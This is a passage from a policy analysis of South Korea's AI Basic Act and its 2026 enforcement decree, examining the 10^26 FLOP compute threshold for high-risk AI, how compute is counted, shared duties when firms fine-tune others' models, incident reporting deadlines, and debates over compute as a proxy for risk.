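The ministry and its critics also disagree about who had a say in the decree. The ministry said it had gathered opinions from civic groups as well as industry, and in The Asia Business Daily's *Enforcement Decree of AI Basic Act Open for Public Comment* the minister promised to reflect "various voices from the field". In *AI Governance and Information Rights. (Part 1)*, an interview published in June 2026 by the Heinrich Böll Foundation, a German political foundation, Chang said that the process had excluded civil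 society and that nobody had consulted the NHRCK about the rules on impact assessments.

Both accounts could be partly true, since a ministry can receive people's opinions without involving them in the drafting. The timing supports the critics, at least on the decree. MSIT held an explanatory session on 24 December, three days after the commission's opinion, and by then already planned to finalize the decree largely as drafted. The groups suspected that the session was mainly for industry, but acknowledged that its discussions were not public.

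Civil society had more success with the Act than with the decree. Chang credits campaigners with removing a clause that would have allowed AI products first and regulated them afterwards. They also got impact assessments and the definition of affected people into the text.

### One practitioner's view

In the opinion piece on the September 2025 draft, Min, a lawyer, reached much the same conclusion as the campaigners. The piece was published by the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists that takes no position on policy. Min called the framework "largely an empty shell" and argued that the government had weakened it by delaying penalties and narrowing its scope. Examples of the narrow scope included the compute threshold, the unchanged list of high-impact fields, the relief for companies that use other developers' AI, and the high size tests for foreign firms.

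Min argued that a threshold ten times the EU's ensures "very few models will ever meet the criteria". The comparison with the EU is correct, but "ever" is too strong, because the threshold is fixed and training runs keep growing. Min did not propose another number and expected meaningful oversight to come from Korea's privacy law instead.

Chang also looks beyond the AI Basic Act, but to separate laws for fields such as health care and labour. Legislators and regulators have since proposed several additions:

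- A bill filed in September 2026 would let people demand an explanation or review of AI decisions, as 김미정 (2026), in *국회, 'AI기본사회법' 발의*, reported.
- The broadcasting and media regulator is planning a law on AI services with a right to refuse their use and a right to an explanation, according to 박준호 (2026), in *방미통위 'AI 이용자보호법' 제정 추진*.
- An amendment to the AI Basic Act would classify AI that strongly influences job assignments and personnel management as high-impact. 안 (2026), in *고영향 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지*, counted it among nine amendment bills filed between 22 June and 3 August.

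Another of those nine bills, from the conservative legislator Kim Sung-won, would let the state designate and manage AI models that might seriously threaten national security or public safety. Its sponsors argued that the Act lacked an adequate system for high-risk models, even though Article 32 was already in force.

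## Where the positions part: who is covered, how compute is counted and whether it tracks risk

### The decree as adopted

The decree that took effect on 22 January 2026 kept the 10^26 FLOP threshold from the November 2025 draft. The more important change was to the legal standing of the two further conditions, state-of-the-art technology and a risk of broad and serious effects. In September 2025 both were in the draft safety notice, and BSA still placed them there in December. But in its comments of 24 August 2026, BSA describes all three conditions as requirements of the decree.

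CCIA had asked for this. MSIT can rewrite a notice by itself, but a change to the decree has to pass regulatory and legal review, a meeting of vice-ministers and the cabinet, according to Shin & Kim's note on the decree's first amendment. The ministry proposed that amendment in May 2026, to take effect on 21 July. The main changes listed in the note concern public purchasing, research institutes, venture funding and support for people with poor access to AI. None of them changes the threshold, and in August BSA still gave 10^26 as the current figure.

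### Which models are above the line

The officials who said in September 2025 that no model yet met the 10^26 FLOP standard were probably wrong if they meant compute alone. Epoch AI, which tracks the compute used to train notable models, had estimated that Grok 3 took between 4 and 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train. The American company xAI had released that model in February 2025. Developers rarely publish their totals, so Epoch works from clues such as chip counts and training time, and its estimates can be several times too high or too low. But Grok 3 would be above the threshold even if the true figure were a third of the estimate. The officials may have counted only models whose developers had disclosed their compute, or may have had the other two conditions in mind.

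By mid-2025 Epoch had counted more than 30 models above 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold. It also projected that about ten would be above 10^26 by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030. If the projection is roughly right, the rule covers few models now but will not stay nearly empty, as Min expected.

Korean developers were much further away. SK Telecom's A.X K1, released in January 2026, was one of the largest models yet built in Korea, with 519 billion parameters. Only 33 billion of them are active at a time, and the company trained it on about 10 trillion tokens. The usual formula gives

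C ≈ 6 × (3.3 × 10^10) × 10^13 ≈ 2 × 10^24

which is a fiftieth of the Korean threshold.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Share of 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| A.X K1 (SK Telecom, January 2026) | about 2 × 10^24, by the formula | 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (DeepSeek, December 2024) | about 3.3 × 10^24, by the formula | 3% |
| Grok 3 (xAI, February 2025) | 4 to 5 × 10^26, Epoch's estimate | 400 to 500% |

This weakens the human rights commission's case for 10^25. The commission objected that no AI in Korea had reached 10^26, but A.X K1 reached only a fifth of 10^25. On this estimate, a 10^25 threshold would have covered more foreign models and still left out one of Korea's largest. The figures also support CCIA's prediction that American developers would be the first to reach the draft decree's threshold, but not its conclusion that this is discrimination.

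Few companies seem worried about Article 32. *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'* (조벼리, 2026) reports that MSIT's help desk for the Act had received 461 online queries by late September 2026. Of these, 212 concerned transparency and 117 high-impact AI, leaving 132 for everything else in the Act.

Compute does not determine who counts as an operator. At a seminar in November, the lawyer Kang Ji-won pointed out that the Act's definition depends on "providing" AI. According to 김, Kang gave the example of a bank that builds its own AI to screen loan applicants. The bank provides loans and uses the AI only internally, so it might conclude that it is neither a developer nor a provider under the Act. Kang did not endorse that reading and wanted the law to rule it out.

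A developer that trained a model far above 10^26 FLOP and used it only for its own research could make the same argument. Such a model could still cause a serious accident, such as by damaging computer systems outside the company. Korean business would like the law to regulate internal use less. In October 2026 the Federation of Korean Industries, a large business lobby, proposed 19 changes to the Act. It complained that AI used only inside a company faces the same regulation as services for customers, according to *사내용 AI까지 규제?* (박동해, 2026).

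### How the draft notice counts compute

The 2026 draft of the safety notice, as BSA quotes it, requires an operator to count toward the total all computation related to training, "including data preprocessing and fine-tuning". The operator may leave out computation that did not contribute substantially to an actual improvement in the AI's performance. The draft does not define a substantial contribution, and BSA wants MSIT to do so.

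The definition could decide whether a model is covered. Take again a model trained on 33 trillion tokens that stands at 9.9 × 10^25, just short of the threshold. Suppose the developer first ran all of that text through a 70-billion-parameter model to remove the worst of it. At two operations per parameter for each token, the filtering would add

2 × (7 × 10^10) × (3.3 × 10^13) ≈ 4.6 × 10^24

and bring the total to about 1.04 × 10^26. The developer would now be over the line unless it could show that the filtering had done little for performance. That would be an odd thing to argue, since better performance is the usual reason for filtering. Failed experiments and abandoned training runs are more natural candidates for exclusion, although a developer may well learn something from them that improves the final model. Near the threshold, then, the number looks more exact than it is.

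The draft also leaves open whether Article 32 applies to models or systems. BSA had already asked in 2025 for it to apply to models, but in August it added a better argument, that the rule measures training compute and training produces the model. A notice may not be able to settle this, because the word "systems" comes from the Act.

### When a second firm crosses the line

Under the draft, Article 32 applies to the developer of a covered AI. An operator whose "substantial change" turns an uncovered AI into a covered one also takes on every Article 32 duty.

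Suppose one firm trains a base model with 9.5 × 10^25 operations and another trains it further with 6 × 10^24, for a total of 1.01 × 10^26. If the further training counts as a substantial change and the model meets the other two conditions, the second firm's duties also cover the base model's original training, even though that firm supplied about 6 per cent of the compute. The first firm has no duties under Article 32, because its own model was below the threshold.

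BSA objects that the second firm is badly placed to do this work. Fine-tuning a model does not give a firm access to the original's training data, architecture, test results or known limits, so the party that knows least about how the AI was built would have to document it. The second firm may not know that it has crossed the threshold, since it would need the first firm's compute total to calculate the combined figure.

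BSA also says that fine-tuning is routine and that firms need to know when it triggers the duties. Routine fine-tuning is unlikely to trigger them, however. Training a model with 500 billion active parameters on two trillion more tokens would take about 6 × 10^24 operations. A more typical fine-tuning run of a billion tokens would take 3 × 10^21, or 0.003 per cent of the threshold, and could push a model over only if the base model was already almost exactly at 10^26.

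In July 2025 xAI said it had spent about as much compute on reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) for Grok 4 as on pre-training. xAI did both stages itself, but if other firms start doing the second stage on somebody else's model, the example above will become much more realistic.

BSA would limit the second firm's duties to the risks its own changes create. It argues that the firm should not be responsible for training decisions it did not make and cannot check. BSA also does not want the base developer to be automatically responsible for what others later do to its model.

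That is fairer to both firms, but in the example nobody would have a duty to assess the risks that came from the first 9.5 × 10^25 operations, even though the finished model was above the threshold. MSIT could close this gap by requiring the base developer to give the second firm the information it needs. The EU's law already requires providers of general-purpose models to give technical documentation to firms that build on them.

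The European Commission's 2025 guidelines also offer a way to define a substantial change. As a rule of thumb, a firm that modifies a general-purpose model becomes a provider itself only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the Korean notice adopted a similar test, the second firm in the example would be exempt, because it used about 6 per cent as much compute as the first. The finished model would then fall outside Article 32 altogether, unless the notice covered the first firm.

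Changes to a model after delivery raise the same problem in liability law. At the November seminar, Jeong Jun-hwa, a researcher at the National Assembly's research service, asked how developers and the companies running a service should share responsibility when later training or an update makes a sound model defective. Jeong wanted records that would let investigators reconstruct what had happened.

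### Reporting incidents

The 2026 draft would require an operator to report a safety incident within 24 hours of becoming aware of it, where the September 2025 draft had allowed seven days. Counting from that report, the operator would have seven days to describe its first response and 15 days to explain the cause, the damage and how it would prevent a repeat.

BSA wants the reporting period to start only when the operator has confirmed an incident, and it opposes a fixed deadline for the final report. It also wants to limit incidents to concrete harm such as death, serious injury or major damage to property. If operators must report every assessed risk that comes true, it warns, they have a reason to assess fewer risks. That warning is fair, but BSA's definition would leave out serious violations of basic rights that injure nobody, such as mass surveillance or discrimination, and Article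 32's third condition names basic rights.

### Compute as a guide to risk

The dispute over how to count compute would matter little if compute were a poor guide to danger. Two papers from 2024, published before MSIT had proposed any threshold, set out the main positions on whether it is a good one.

In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Heim and Koessler defend using compute to pick out models for closer examination, though they regard it as a crude proxy for risk. They would base the precautions for each model on the results of that examination. Models trained with more compute have tended to be more capable, and more capable models can do more harm. A developer can estimate its compute before training starts, when there is no model to test, and outsiders can check the figure. Developers also have a reason not to evade the threshold by training with less compute, because the model will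 usually be worse.

In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), Hooker argues that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Llama 3 8B soon outperformed Falcon 180B, a 2023 model, with less than a twentieth of the parameters and roughly a fifth of the compute. Better data, further training and more computation during use can all make a model more capable without adding much to its training compute. Hooker concludes that fixed thresholds are likely to fail, and prefers thresholds that are adjusted as the field changes, combined with other measures of risk.

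Later evidence has mostly strengthened Hooker's side on what compute misses:

- **Training efficiency.** DeepSeek-V3, CCIA's example of a capable model that the rule would miss, would have escaped the commission's preferred 10^25 as well.
- **Distillation**, in which a developer trains a small model on the output of a stronger one. In January 2025 DeepSeek fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on answers from its reasoning model R1. The small model solved 72.6 per cent of the problems in a 2024 American mathematics competition, against 63.6 per cent for OpenAI's o1-mini.
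- **Reasoning at run time.** Muennighoff and colleagues, in *s1* (2025), fine-tuned a model of the same size on only 1,000 examples. Making it think for longer before it answered raised its score on that competition from 50 to 57 per cent. None of that extra thinking counts as training compute.

Even among one company's models, a model trained with more compute can be less capable. Epoch judged in 2025 that OpenAI had probably used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, an earlier and generally weaker model.

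These results are about ability, mainly in mathematics, and a model that is good at competition problems is not necessarily dangerous. They also don't refute all of Heim and Koessler's case, because distillation needs a stronger model to learn from, and someone has to train that model first. Pilz, Heim and Brown argued in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) that the biggest spenders on compute will tend to discover new abilities first, and that others will reach them later at lower cost. A compute threshold may therefore catch the first model with a dangerous ability but miss later ones trained with less compute.

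Ho and colleagues at Epoch estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, performance that took 10^26 FLOP in January 2026 would take 10^25 a little over two years later. Lowering the threshold tenfold, as the commission wanted, would keep models at that level covered for about that long. The estimate is rough, with a plausible range of five to 14 months per halving, and it covers language models only up to 2023.

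Korea's rule follows Heim and Koessler's advice in using compute first and judgement second. But they wanted the threshold to trigger an examination, whereas in Korea the duty to assess risks begins only if the AI already poses a broad and serious risk. A developer therefore has to do part of the assessment to find out whether the duty applies, and if it decides that its model is safe enough, it may have nothing to file. Deadlines in the September 2025 draft ran from "confirmation", so perhaps the ministry intends to check for itself. Requiring a short notification for every model above 10^26 FLOP, before anyone applied the other two tests, would remove the difficulty with little added burden.

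### Changing the rule

Kim Sung-won's bill of 3 August 2026 would let the state designate high-risk models, which might bring in small, dangerous models that the compute threshold misses. 안 reports that the bill's sponsors were thinking especially of cyber threats to critical infrastructure. The European Commission has a comparable power to designate general-purpose models below the EU's compute threshold. Designation would remove some of the predictability that MSIT wanted from a numerical threshold, because developers could no longer be sure they were exempt just by calculating their compute. Much would depend on the criteria for designation and on any right of appeal.

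Government policy may work against the bill. On 6 November the National AI Strategy Committee adopted principles under which ministries should amend the AI Basic Act or other existing laws before writing new ones, and should clarify companies' duties rather than add to them (김 2026, *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선*). The bill meets the first principle because it is an amendment, but it would probably fail the second. The committee made an exception for cases in which a danger to life, physical safety or basic rights has become real and existing law cannot address it. A serious cyberattack using a model below 10^26 FLOP might qualify, but only after it had caused harm.

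A study group of about 50 people, which MSIT set up in late March 2026, is conducting the broader review of the Act. Its three divisions cover academic and legal questions, industry, and civil society, so critics who felt shut out of the decree now have a formal place. BSA, also a member, expects the group to consider whether cumulative compute is still a suitable criterion, whether the duties should apply to models or systems, and who should bear them, so it asked MSIT to hold back the safety notice until the review is over. It argued that companies would otherwise build procedures around rules that might soon change. However, a delay would also leave companies subject to Article 32 without the definitions that BSA says they need.

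In September a smaller working group began turning the discussions into draft clauses, and the ministry planned to pursue the reforms in the last quarter of the year. 이나연 (2026), in *AI기본법 연구반, 조문화 착수*, reported that the drafters would also look at AI agents, robots and the bills before the National Assembly, but mentioned no decision on the compute threshold. An official said the group may propose two or more versions of a clause where members disagree sharply.
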